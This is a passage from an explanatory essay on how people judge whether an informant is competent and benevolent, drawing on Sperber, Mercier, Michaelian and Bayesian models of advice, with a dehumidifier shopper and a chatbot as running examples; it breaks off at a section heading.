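# Judging whether a source knows and whether it means well when no motive is visible

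## Judging whether a speaker knows and whether a speaker means well

People learn most of what they know about the world from others, whether from a parent, a newspaper or the label on a medicine bottle. Psychologists, philosophers and communication researchers have long studied how people decide which sources to believe. They mostly split the decision into two judgements: whether the source knows what it is talking about and whether it means to tell the truth. People often make the second judgement by looking for signs of self-interest, such as a sales commission. This becomes difficult when they see no such signs, either because there is no motive or because somebody has concealed it.

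A woman with a damp, unheated basement wants a dehumidifier. A friend, a salesman and a chatbot all recommend the same model, but she will probably not give their advice equal weight. Rieh and Danielson, in *Credibility*, a review of research from several disciplines, note that people may assume their friends tell the truth and view salespeople as lacking in credibility, regardless of what the particular friend or salesman says. The findings they review on machines are mixed. In one experiment users saw expert systems (older advice-giving programs that apply fixed rules) as more objective than human advisers, while in another they placed more confidence in the humans. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes a pattern called deferred trust, in which people who distrust the humans available to them shift their reliance to an AI system that seems more competent or more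 neutral. This fits the shopper fairly well, since she can't see any commission behind the chatbot's advice.

### What makes an informant reliable

An informant here is anyone or anything from which a person takes a claim, including the friend, the salesman and the chatbot. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) set two conditions for a reliable informant. The informant must be competent, which means having genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, which means intending to share that information with the audience. Benevolence in this sense is narrower than kindness, since it includes an engineer who dislikes the shopper but tells her the truth and excludes a friend who comforts her with a falsehood.

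Carl Hovland's group at Yale drew an earlier version of this distinction in the early 1950s. It divided a communicator's credibility into expertise (how far the audience thinks the communicator can make valid assertions) and trustworthiness (how far it thinks the communicator intends to make them). In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles under different names. Opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases under a credible name and 6.6% under a discredited one. However, paired names such as Robert Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in apparent knowledge as well as apparent motive.

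A person's competence and benevolence both vary with the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one herself. The shopper's friend may know all about running a dehumidifier in a heated bathroom and nothing about cold basements. The salesman may be honest with his sister, or with anyone once he has met his monthly target. So trust ought to depend on the topic, the audience and the circumstances. Adjusting trust in this way takes effort, though, and people commonly rely on a general impression instead. They form such impressions quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues report, ratings of how trustworthy a face looked after a tenth of a second correlated at .73 with ratings made without a time limit. A shopper who simply thinks of her friend as trustworthy is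 apt to forget to ask whether the friend has used her dehumidifier in a cold basement.

Competence and benevolence can come apart in every combination. Suppose that the model in question ices up and stops working in a cold room.

| | Means to tell this buyer the truth | Does not mean to |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows about cold rooms** | A neighbour who repairs dehumidifiers warns her that the model ices up. | The salesman has seen the returned machines and recommends it anyway, because he has twenty to clear. |
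| **Does not know** | The friend loves the one in her heated bathroom and has never tried it in the cold. | An online reviewer who has never switched one on praises whichever model pays the highest commission. |

The reviewer might be right about some other machine by luck, since a person who neither knows nor cares what is true will sometimes say something true. The friend's mistake is harder to detect. She is sincere and gains nothing, so examining her motives won't reveal the mistake, which comes entirely from what she knows.

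### Indifference as a failure of benevolence

An informant can fail to be benevolent without malice or greed. On Sperber and colleagues' definition, she also fails if she makes assertions that she does not regard as true "through either indifference or malevolence". She need not want to give the audience a false belief; she may just not care whether the belief is true.

Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's authors, later gave an example of this in his book *Not Born Yesterday*, which Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes. A customer asks a used-car salesman whether he knows of any accidents the car has been in, and he says no. He may know of one, or he may never have tried to find out, even though the dealership bought the car at a suspiciously low price. Mercier thinks the difference matters little to the customer, who ends up with a bad car either way. He also doubts that deceit is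 the main danger in communication, because a lie takes work to invent and keep consistent, whereas "negligence is the default".

Traditions of Conflict, an anthropology blog, objects that the example hardly separates deceit from negligence. A salesman who knows about the crash can plan around it, which gives him an edge over a colleague who doesn't know, but both use the customer's ignorance for their own gain. Deceit and negligence then look like neighbouring points on a spectrum of self-interested manipulation. This seems right about salesmen, since the one who never checked the car's history had a good reason not to. But people can also be indifferent to the truth when no sale is involved. Someone who remarks over lunch that a brand is "supposed to be good", with no idea whether it is, is negligent in Mercier's sense even though they have nothing to gain.

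So benevolence, as defined, can differ from what people look for when they try to judge it. If they look for somebody with something to gain, a source with nothing to gain will pass. It can still fail the definition, because having no reason to mislead is different from intending to inform. A chatbot may be the clearest example. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to share true information with the shopper, so on a literal reading it fails the condition without any ill will. One can reply that the condition only makes sense for things capable of intending something, and that a chatbot no more fails it than a thermometer does. In that case, the shopper can only ask how accurate the chatbot itself is, not whether it is benevolent.

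### Vigilance towards the source and towards the content

Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental mechanisms by which people guard against accidental or deliberate misinformation from others. They distinguish it from distrust, because a vigilant person can still trust others, though not blindly. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because each of them loosely monitors where the others are heading and pays closer attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive.

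Part of this vigilance concerns the source. The audience judges whether the informant knows (the competence check) and whether the informant means to tell this audience the truth (the benevolence check). The informant's manner is surprisingly little help with the benevolence check. Sperber and colleagues, summarising the research on lie detection, conclude that spotting lies from non-verbal behaviour is hard even for trained observers, and even when the liars are three years old. An audience will often do better to consider the informant's incentive, meaning what the informant, or whoever stands behind it, gains if the audience believes the claim or acts on it. A claim can be true even when the informant has an incentive to make it. A salesman may be recommending the best machine in the shop, but he might have said the same thing about a worse one, so his saying it gives the shopper less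 reason to believe it.

Vigilance can also apply to the content of a claim, regardless of who makes it. A valid proof is convincing even when it comes from a crook, and a man who says aloud "I am mute" refutes himself however honest he is. Most claims neither prove nor refute themselves, so the hearer has to compare them with what she already believes. Sperber and colleagues argue that she doesn't need to search her whole memory to do this, because understanding a claim already brings some related beliefs to mind, and she will tend to notice any conflict with them in the process.

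When a claim contradicts what the hearer believes, her response depends on how much she trusts the source and how confident she is in her own belief. If she thinks the source unreliable, she can reject the claim. If she thinks it authoritative and her own belief was only a guess, she can correct the belief, as when a man who looks about 22 mentions that he is 29. The choice is harder when she is confident of both, and checking the claim may then lower her trust in the source. In one of the paper's examples, the hearer believes that Gil is a doctor, but Lucy, whom she trusts, tells her that he is only 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so the hearer must either stop believing that Gil is a doctor or trust Lucy less.

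The shopper could do the same. If she knows that her basement is 8°C in January and has read that this type of machine ices up well above that temperature, the recommendation will look doubtful whoever makes it. Checking the content catches honest mistakes as readily as lies, and she doesn't have to guess anyone's motives. But she would need to know something about dehumidifiers, and she was asking for advice because she didn't.

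### Language models and hallucinations

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained to continue text from a very large collection. At each step, the program assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the word that actually follows slightly more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the program can fluently continue almost any passage, including a question. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare alternative answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more frequent.

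A hallucination is a fluent, plausible and false statement that a language model produces. If the shopper asks about cold rooms, the answer might wrongly give 2°C as the dehumidifier's lowest operating temperature, in the same confident wording as the correct size of the water tank. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) lists hallucinations among the undesirable effects that training on human feedback can introduce. Nobody profits from the wrong temperature, and the manufacturer may have to take the dehumidifier back.

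### Error without a motive and hidden incentives

The invented temperature and the friend's advice are both errors without a motive, meaning false claims that the informant did not intend as false and gains nothing from. People made such errors long before chatbots existed, but a mistaken friend can at least say, if asked, that she has only used the thing in a bathroom.

A hidden incentive is one that shapes a claim while the audience sees no sign of it. Suppose the company behind the chatbot takes an undisclosed fee from the manufacturer for every sale that follows a recommendation. Or suppose the company takes no fee, but the chatbot assembled its answer from web pages, and the manufacturer wrote the most detailed one. In the second case the chatbot, like the shopper, has to evaluate its sources, and some evidence suggests that language models do this badly. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026)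 tested six models in over a million trials in which they had to combine several sources, one of which supported its claim with fabricated statistics. The models could reliably detect such fabrications in isolation. When combining sources, however, they treated the same kind of statistic as valid and endorsed the source even when their written reasoning had flagged the problem. A seller's invented figure could plausibly enter a product recommendation the same way, with no sign that it came from a seller.

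The hallucinated temperature and the paid-for recommendation look alike to the shopper, since both are confident text with no visible commission, but they call for different precautions. Asking who profits might expose the fee but wouldn't correct the temperature. The shopper could correct the temperature by reading the manufacturer's specifications and still not discover the fee, especially if the fee only determined which of several decent machines the chatbot named.

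Researchers and philosophers have taken four main views of how people judge such sources, or how they should. The first is that vigilance evolved mainly as a defence against self-interested deception, so people would be less guarded when they see nobody who stands to gain. The second is that people weigh motive and knowledge together when deciding how far to believe a claim, so a source without a motive still has to show that it knows. The third is that a language model cannot testify at all because it has no intention to inform anyone, so it is a mistake to ask whether it means well. The fourth is that there is a motive after all, either in the developer who profits from the model or in the training that shaped its answers.

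## The view that vigilance evolved mainly against self-interest

On this view, people guard against misinformation chiefly because others can gain by misleading them. Sperber and colleagues argue for it on evolutionary grounds, beginning with why honest mistakes matter less. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, since each of us is one of the "other people" to everyone else, and they know things we don't. Assuming that everyone else is competent would therefore work fairly well. Checking for competence might work better, depending on how much effort the checks take and how accurate they are.

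Differing interests cause more trouble. A hearer wants information that is true and relevant to her, while a speaker wants to influence the hearer, for example to make a sale, and does best by saying whatever is most likely to work, true or false. Often the truth works, and Sperber and colleagues note that telling it is generally easier than lying. Parents teaching their own children have little reason to mislead them. But people also talk to many others whose interests only partly overlap with theirs, and in those cases a falsehood sometimes serves the speaker better.

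Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hearer gains 1 unit from believing a true claim and loses 4 from believing a false one. If 10% of what she hears is false, believing everything gains her an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 units per claim. At 20% she gains nothing. At 30% she loses 0.5 per claim and would do better to stop listening, and speakers would then have no reason to keep talking. Since people do still talk and listen, Sperber and colleagues infer that hearers can adjust their trust well enough to keep communication worthwhile for both sides, and that this ability must have evolved together with communication. They call several of their assumptions "rather speculative". The argument makes it likely that something limits harmful falsehoods, but vigilance by hearers is only one possible explanation.

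### Mercier's open vigilance

Hugo Mercier develops the same idea in the *Introduction* to *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that believing whatever one hears is beneficial only when interests coincide, as they do among the cells of a body or the bees in a hive. Human interests seldom coincide that closely, and even a pregnant woman has reasons to mistrust the chemical signals her fetus sends. Mercier calls the mechanisms that let people accept most useful messages and reject most harmful ones "open vigilance." As with epistemic vigilance, people use them to assess both the message and the speaker. For Mercier, assessing the speaker includes judging what she knows, what she intends, and whether the hearer can hold her accountable if she turns out to be wrong.

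In *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, an article for Reason, Mercier argues that our ancestors became more vigilant as they became more open, moving from a few fixed signals to talking about anything at all. He compares communication to diet. Koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves, but rats and humans will try nearly anything that looks edible, so they also have to learn what makes them ill. If he is right, people whose vigilance is disrupted should fall back on a "conservative core" and become more stubborn. Mercier rejects the view that liars and their audiences were in an arms race, each continually outdoing the other, which would imply that a tired or distracted audience loses its newest defences and believes almost anything.

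Much of Mercier's evidence comes from failed persuasion. Of about 4,400 American soldiers held captive in the Korean War, 23 chose to go to China, and Mercier suspects that none was a real convert, since they had reason to fear a court martial at home. Flyers and automated calls have almost no net effect on American presidential elections. Such cases are hard to reconcile with general gullibility, but they are weak evidence of how people treat a source with no visible motive, because prisoners know what their captors want and voters know what a campaign flyer is for.

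Mercier also describes being conned himself. A respectable-looking man once stopped him in the street, said he was a doctor who had lost his wallet, and asked for twenty euros for a cab. He handed over a business card and promised his secretary would wire the money back. Mercier paid, but there was no such doctor. The man's interest in the twenty euros was obvious, but the card made him seem accountable.

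### What follows when no motive is visible

If people look mainly for signs of self-interest, they should be less vigilant when they find none. Sperber and colleagues do not make this prediction, nor does Mercier in the introduction or the article. It is an inference from their premises.

Sperber and colleagues come closest to this view when they describe how people understand speech. To work out what a speaker means, the hearer tentatively trusts the speaker and interprets the words as if she were going to accept them. She then accepts them only if her vigilance turns up no reasons to doubt. An interest in deceiving her would be one such reason, and on this view a particularly important one, but a chatbot with no visible commission doesn't give her that reason.

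She may still have other reasons. In *How Gullible Are We?*, a review of the evidence, Mercier (2017) concludes that people adjust their trust to a source's competence as well as its benevolence, and check its claims against what they already believe. In the Reason article he adds that people who lack the right cues reject messages that don't fit their existing views. Changing their minds takes long-established trust, clear expertise and sound arguments. The absence of a motive to lie doesn't provide any of these. He thinks the modern world, where people often have no idea where a claim came from, takes open vigilance outside its "comfort zone", but he expects the resulting mistakes to be mostly rejections of good information, such as the evidence for vaccines.

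So the prediction has to be narrower: the lack of a visible motive should matter most for claims that fit what the audience already thinks, or on which it has no view. If a chatbot told the woman with the damp basement that dehumidifiers make rooms wetter, she would object whether or not anyone stood to profit. But she has no opinion about the lowest temperature at which a particular dehumidifier works, so nothing she believes would make her doubt an invented figure of 2°C. Given Mercier's point about accountability, she might be warier of the chatbot than of a friend, because she can't hold it responsible next winter.

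### Whether people believe first and check later

All this assumes that people can hold off believing a claim while they assess it. In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that they can't. In a typical experiment, as Sperber and colleagues describe it, participants tried to learn words of Hopi, a Native American language. They saw sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. On some trials a second task distracted them from the signal. When tested later, they tended to remember false sentences from those trials as true. Gilbert concluded that people automatically accept a statement when they take it in, and need a further effort to reject it.

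If he were right, motive would matter less than we have assumed in this section. The shopper would at first believe the salesman just as she believed the chatbot. Noticing his commission could help her reject his claim only afterwards, and only if nothing distracted her.

Sperber and colleagues object that nothing follows for the participants if a Monishna is not a star. They had no reason to spend effort on the question, and when forced to guess they might well guess "true", because somebody had at least asserted it. Learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false, by contrast, would be informative. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with such statements and no longer found automatic acceptance. In Mercier's account of this research, people's first response is to reject "soft soap is edible" and to doubt even "John is a liberal". Sperber and colleagues also argue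 that if people examine claims only when circumstances call for it, as Gilbert's theory holds, they already need some vigilance to recognise those circumstances.

The reply counts against the claim that people automatically believe everything they read, but it doesn't show that they check relevant claims well. The 2°C figure is relevant to the shopper, so she probably won't absorb it as passively as a Hopi word, but she still has to find something wrong with it. Gilbert's result may apply better to details in a long answer that she doesn't care about, such as the year the company was founded.

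### Whether speakers keep themselves honest

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian accepts that something keeps communication reliable but doubts that it is hearers' vigilance. *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) relies on research on lie detection. One large survey found that people's average accuracy is about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. People also look for the wrong signs. In a study covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Yet of 46 studies of whether they do, only five found that liars avert their gaze more often than truth-tellers, while six found the opposite and 35 found no relationship.

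Even the few points above chance may owe little to the hearers' skill. Michaelian borrows an analogy from the communication researcher Timothy Levine, in which students take a true-or-false test with 100 questions and nearly all score about 55. Because the scores vary so little, ten questions may have been so easy that everyone got them right, with everyone guessing at the other ninety, rather than each student having learned a tenth of the material. Similarly, a few liars may be so transparent that almost anybody can catch them, while the rest go undetected.

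Michaelian reasons that if hearers miss most lies and communication still works, most speakers must be telling the truth. He explains this honesty by the fact that lying can ruin a reputation, usually feels bad, and is hard work. The liar has to suppress the truth, which comes to mind automatically, and keep the invented story coherent. When most speakers are honest, hearers save effort by believing them by default and investigating only when something seems odd, such as sudden nervousness. Michaelian allows that this habit may have worked better in small groups, where lies tended to come out later, than it does in a life full of one-time encounters.

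Dan Sperber's reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), holds that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. The 2010 paper had already suggested how this could happen, which is that vigilance narrows the range of situations in which lying benefits the speaker. A grocer with accurate scales may never consider cheating, but honesty is good business partly because his customers would leave if they caught him cheating. A low rate of detection wouldn't refute this, because vigilance could still deter lying, just as police can deter crime while making few arrests.

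Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as vigilance. Michaelian reserves the word for detecting deception while it is happening. He agrees that people often discover lies afterwards, from physical evidence or from other people, and that liars then suffer for it, but he classes this as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. On Sperber and colleagues' broader definition, a shopper who remembers that a salesman misled her last year and discounts his advice is being vigilant. Vigilant hearers are then responsible for the damage to a liar's reputation. They are also responsible for some of the mental effort of lying, since liars watch themselves and their audience partly because they fear being doubted. Liars would still have to make an effort to suppress the truth even if their audience were perfectly credulous.

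*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016) offers a way to combine the two positions. It hypothesizes that people care about seeming honest, to themselves as well as to others, because their ancestors needed others to choose them as partners, and those others chose carefully. According to the paper, people satisfy this concern by judging their own behaviour with the mechanisms they use to assess other people. A speaker's conscience would then be both a real reason for honesty and a product of vigilant audiences. This seems the best answer to Michaelian, although it remains a hypothesis. It doesn't support the idea that people can spot a liar by watching him, which Sperber and colleagues had themselves given up.

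The two accounts make similar predictions about a source with no visible motive. On Sperber's account, the hearer relaxes because she sees no motive to deceive her. On Michaelian's, she accepts claims by default, and a chatbot's fluent text shows no signs of nervousness, such as stammering or sweating. Finding that people believe a chatbot's errors would not decide between the two accounts. A better test would give people the same claim with and without an obvious motive behind it. If the motive made no difference, default acceptance would look like the better description.

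### Whether informants err no more than their audience

Like Sperber and colleagues, Michaelian accepts that honest informants are mostly right. He suggests that natural selection should have favoured people who form true beliefs, because false beliefs generally harm the people who hold them, but he notes that other philosophers have challenged such evolutionary arguments. His argument is plausible for informants who live in the same world as their audience and suffer from their own mistakes. For example, a friend who is wrong about cold rooms may end up with mould in her own basement.

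A language model has no basement, but its developer has reasons to reduce its errors, since customers may leave, and the model could well be wrong less often than the friend. But a low average error rate is a poor guide to any particular answer if the errors come where the hearer wouldn't expect them. She knows about the heated bathroom, so she has a rough idea of where her friend's knowledge stops. By contrast, a chatbot might explain correctly why coils ice up and then invent the temperature at which it happens.

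With the invented numbers from earlier, if a chatbot is wrong in 5% of its answers, the shopper gains an average of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 units per claim by believing all of them, so blind reliance seems worthwhile. But if its errors cluster and it is wrong 30% of the time about exact specifications, she loses an average of 0.5 units per claim by believing it on those. She can't tell from its general record that she has moved to a kind of question on which it is less reliable.

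People who use the same model may also share its errors. In discussing rumours and reputations, Sperber and colleagues point out that wide agreement is good evidence only when people reached their views independently. They suspect that vigilance about this is "short-sighted" outside face-to-face conversation. Two friends who own different dehumidifiers will probably make different mistakes. But if both asked the same chatbot, they may pass on the same wrong temperature, and the shopper could easily take the second answer as confirmation of the first.

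Sperber and colleagues (2010) discuss one machine source, Google, whose rankings people trust while knowing little or nothing about how it produces them. They say this trust is not entirely blind, because people adopted the search engine after seeing it work, and they look first at the top results without being committed to believing them. This defence partly applies to chatbots, since a record of success is evidence of competence whatever the motive. But a search engine sends the shopper to pages she can judge one by one, while a chatbot may give her only the claim. Her good experience with the chatbot also comes from answers she could check, and she can't check the temperature until January.

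## The view that people weigh motive and knowledge together

A recommendation is evidence only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it if it were wrong. The salesman might have praised the dehumidifier whether or not it worked well because he wanted the commission, and the friend might have done the same because she has never tried it in the cold. According to this view, listeners infer from a statement why the speaker might have made it. A listener who finds no motive can rule out self-interest, but she still has to ask whether the speaker knows if the statement is true.

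Several groups of researchers have built mathematical models of this reasoning using Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. If a speaker is twice as likely to recommend a machine when it is the better one as when it isn't, hearing the recommendation should double the odds that it is better.

### A model of the speaker's motives

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, begin with a speaker who wants to influence what a listener does, such as which product she buys. The same model appears, with larger experiments, in the preprint *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). Each action the listener could take, *a*, brings a reward to her, R_L(a), and a reward to the speaker, R_S(a). The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

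R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

The number λ (lambda) measures the speaker's benevolence. It runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about himself, to 1, for one who cares only about the listener. Benevolence in this sense is closer to ordinary kindness than to benevolence as Sperber and colleagues define it, because it is concern for the listener's welfare rather than for the truth.

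To choose what to say, the speaker imagines a naive listener who takes every statement at face value. For each possible statement *u*, he considers how likely this listener is to take each action, written π(a | u), and adds up the joint rewards weighted by those probabilities. He is more likely to choose statements that score well:

P(u) ∝ exp{β × Σ R_joint(a) × π(a | u)}

The sum runs over all the actions, and β measures how reliably he picks the statement that best serves his goals. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and at a high value he nearly always picks the best one.

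The real listener, unlike a naive one, knows how the speaker chooses and reasons backwards from his recommendation. For each value the product might have for her, she asks how likely this speaker would be to recommend it, and combines the answer with what she believed beforehand. If she is unsure about his reward or his benevolence, she averages over the possibilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shopper is choosing between dehumidifiers A and B. One is worth 1 to her and the other 0, with even odds on which is which. A naive listener would buy whichever machine the speaker recommends, and β is 5. The speaker is a stranger with λ = 0.3 who earns a reward of 1 if she buys A. When B is the better machine, recommending A gives him a joint reward of 0.7, and recommending B gives him 0.3, so he recommends A 88% of the time. When A is better, he recommends it 99% of the time. Since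 he says much the same thing in both cases, his recommendation should raise her belief that A is better from 0.50 to only 0.53. The same calculation for other speakers gives these beliefs:

| Speaker's benevolence | Speaker earns nothing | Speaker earns from A |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| λ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The commission removes most of the stranger's credibility but barely affects the credibility of someone who cares about the shopper. A speaker who doesn't care about her at all (λ = 0) gives her no information even when he earns nothing, because he has no reason to prefer one recommendation to the other. So even in a model built around motives, a speaker with no incentive is worth believing only if he cares what happens to the listener.

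The drop from 0.82 to 0.53 is an example of what statisticians call "explaining away". Oktar and colleagues illustrate it with water on a window. Rain would explain the water, but if you notice that the sprinkler is on, rain becomes less likely, even if the sprinkler comes on at random. In the same way, the commission explains the recommendation without the machine having to be good. The listener can reason this way without assuming that whatever profits the speaker harms her.

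### Testing the model

The 2025 preprint reports two online experiments with participants in the United States. In the first, 626 adults each considered one kind of decision: a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit-card version, someone says they have done a lot of research, calls the new DoubleCash card the best, and gives the participant a link to sign up. This person was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. The other two versions also paired each of four informants with each of four levels of incentive.

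Afterwards, participants rated how much each informant cared about them and how good it would be to get each bonus. The researchers used these ratings for λ and R_S, so the model's predictions reflected what each participant thought of the speakers. They also fitted three parameters to the data. Two accounted for random variation in the speaker's and the naive listener's choices, and the third rescaled the benevolence ratings.

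Participants believed advice more when they thought the informant was benevolent, and less when the bonus was larger. As the model predicts, the bonus had less effect when the informant was benevolent. Across the 16 combinations, the model's average predictions correlated with participants' average ratings at .96 for credit cards, .94 for houses and .99 for medicine.

Such high correlations don't show that people's reasoning resembles the model's. People could just be subtracting the incentive from the benevolence (λ − R_S). The preprint compares this shortcut with an older family of models that includes those in *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility*, by Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976). In one of their experiments, people judged the value of used cars from the standard guide price and the estimate of a friend whose knowledge of mechanics varied.

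The subtraction rule fitted the first experiment slightly better than the full model, accounting for 31.9% of the variation against 31.7%. It also had a lower score on the Akaike information criterion, 31,772 against 32,432. This criterion measures how well a model predicts the data, with a penalty for each adjustable number, and lower scores are better. The difference in scores looks large only because there were about 10,000 ratings. The full model was better at predicting how the effect of a bonus shrinks as benevolence rises, which the rule can't capture because it subtracts the same amount for everyone.

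The second experiment, with 555 participants, distinguished the model from the subtraction rule by making the speaker's gain good for the listener as well. In one version, speaker and listener split the referral bonus equally. In another, the houses with high commissions had owners who urgently needed to sell and had cut the price. In the third, drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. In these conditions, participants believed the advice more when the incentive was larger. The model took account of how strongly each participant thought the rewards were linked, and its predictions correlated with the average ratings at .96 in all three versions. The subtraction rule's predictions tended to go in the wrong direction, with correlations of −.59, −.21 and −.49.

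Adding the incentive instead of subtracting it would have worked here but failed in the first experiment, so no single rule of this kind accounts for both. The preprint leaves open the possibility that people switch between simple rules to suit the situation.

The second experiment is weaker evidence of reasoning about the speaker than these figures suggest. A participant who gets $500 of a $1,000 bonus has a reason to like the card, whatever they think of the person recommending it. A price cut likewise makes a house a better deal regardless of what the agent says. The researchers also explained how the rewards were linked, tested participants on this, and excluded 83 who hadn't understood. The results still show that people don't automatically discount a recommendation because the speaker gains from it, which is enough to refute the subtraction rule.

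The medical version raises a different problem. If a company pays doctors for successfully treating patients, a large payment suggests that the doctor is good at treating them. Participants may have trusted the better-paid doctor because they took the payment as a sign of knowledge.

### The missing competence term

The model can't represent that possibility, because its speaker always knows what is good for the listener. The true reward R_L is a direct input to his choice of what to say, so he may try to steer her away from the better machine, but he is never mistaken about which one it is. The randomness in β can't stand in for ignorance, because it makes him sometimes choose the wrong words, whereas a person who doesn't know about cold rooms chooses the right words for a false belief.

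If the shopper set λ close to 1 for her friend, the model would have her trust the friend as much about cold basements as about heated bathrooms. The credit-card version of the experiments couldn't reveal this problem because every informant claimed to have done a lot of research. In an earlier study of 77 people, Oktar and colleagues asked how competent each character was at judging credit cards, but their equations don't include competence.

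This is deliberate, since they set out to explain how people judge motives and note that psychologists had already studied competence extensively. It becomes a limitation when people apply the model more widely. For instance, *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a benchmark for language models that have to judge sponsored advice. A listener could match the benchmark perfectly and still believe every source that is sincere but ignorant.

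### A model with both knowledge and helpfulness

*Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) presents an earlier model that does include competence. The model is meant to explain how young children decide whom to believe about the names of objects. In it, an informant either knows the right name (k = 1) or doesn't (k = 0), and is either trying to help (h = 1) or trying to mislead (h = −1).

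The informant first forms a belief, *b*, about the name. A knowledgeable informant believes the right one, while an ignorant informant believes one of the *n* possible names at random. The informant then chooses a name to say, ℓ, according to this rule:

P(ℓ | b, h) ∝ P(b | ℓ, h)^h

The right-hand side contains the probability that the listener will share the informant's belief after hearing ℓ. When h is 1, the informant favours names that make this likely. When h is −1, the exponent gives the reciprocal of the probability, so the informant avoids those names. The listener can't observe the informant's belief, so she considers every belief the informant might have. She uses the name she hears to infer simultaneously what the true name is, whether the informant knows it, and whether the informant is trying to help.

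A simplified version shows how these judgements affect one another. Suppose there are four possible names, a helpful informant always says what she believes, and an unhelpful one never does. The listener starts with a probability of 0.6 that the informant is knowledgeable and, independently, 0.6 that she is helpful. A knowledgeable informant is always right if she is helpful and always wrong if she isn't. An ignorant informant guesses, so she is right a quarter of the time whether or not she is helpful.

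When the listener already knows what the object is called, a correct name from the informant raises the probability that she is knowledgeable to 0.78 and the probability that she is helpful to 0.91. A wrong name lowers them to 0.44 and 0.33, since the listener can't tell an ignorant informant from a deceptive one. But if the listener had been certain that the informant meant well, only ignorance could explain the mistake, and the probability that she is knowledgeable would fall to zero. So a mistake should damage a source's reputation for knowledge more when the source has no motive to mislead. A shopper who thinks the chatbot has nothing to gain, and then catches it inventing a temperature, has more reason to doubt its knowledge than if she had suspected a trick.

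With starting probabilities of 0.6 for most cases, the full model's predictions correlated at .82 with the results of four experiments on four-year-olds. Shafto and colleagues report that versions with only knowledge or only intent could not explain those results. The model's informants are either helpful or hostile, but its formula could also represent an indifferent one. Setting h to 0 makes every name equally likely, so an expert who doesn't care what she says is as uninformative as someone who is guessing.

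Adults also consider both motive and knowledge when somebody describes the source to them. In five experiments reported in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to judge the value of used cars. The people who had examined the cars varied in mechanical expertise and were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral. The data indicated that expertise acted as an amplifier rather than adding a fixed amount to a source's credibility. A buyer can also correct for a known bias, for example by taking a few hundred pounds off when the seller's friend values a car at £5,000. But if the friend knows nothing about cars, the buyer can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

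People often have no description of a source and must judge its motive and knowledge from the same behaviour. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) describes how citizens distrust an expert's advice both when it stays the same, which suggests bias, and when it changes, which suggests limited knowledge, so an expert who tries to remove one suspicion can create the other.

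### An illustration with three sources

A small example with invented numbers combines an incentive with imperfect knowledge. A speaker recommends option A over option B to a listener who had thought each equally likely to be better. The speaker correctly perceives which is better with probability *c*. With probability *h* (now a number between 0 and 1), the speaker reports what they perceive. Otherwise they recommend A, which pays them.

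If A really is better, the chance of hearing "A" is hc + (1 − h). If B is better, it is h(1 − c) + (1 − h). With even starting odds, the belief that the recommendation warrants is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which simplifies to:

P(A is better | the speaker recommends A) = (1 − h(1 − c)) / (2 − h)

Suppose an expert has an incentive to recommend A. She judges correctly which option is better with probability c = 0.9 and reports her judgment honestly with probability h = 0.5. Otherwise, she recommends A regardless. She therefore recommends A 95% of the time when it is better and 55% of the time when it is worse. If both options were equally likely to be better beforehand, a listener who hears her recommend A should put the probability that A is better at 0.95 / 1.50, or about 0.63.

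| Source | c | h | Warranted belief | Belief if the listener sees no motive and assumes expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with an incentive | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Expert without an incentive | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Poor source without an incentive | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The listener in the last column is right only about the honest expert. She overestimates the expert with a hidden incentive by 0.27 and the poor source by 0.30. Looking into motives would correct only the first error, just as it would expose the chatbot's undisclosed fee but not its invented temperature.

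She mistakenly treats the absence of a motive as evidence of expertise. If she thought c equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6, a source she knew to be honest would warrant a belief of 0.75. Suppose instead that she is sure of the speaker's expertise but thinks there is a 20% chance that A secretly pays them, with h = 0.5 if it does. The recommendation then warrants a belief of 0.83. It should also raise her suspicion from 20% to 27%, because speakers whom A pays recommend it more often.

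When an expert with an incentive recommends B, the listener should still believe the advice at the full 0.90, because in this example the speaker never recommends B for money.

### Whether people reason this way unprompted

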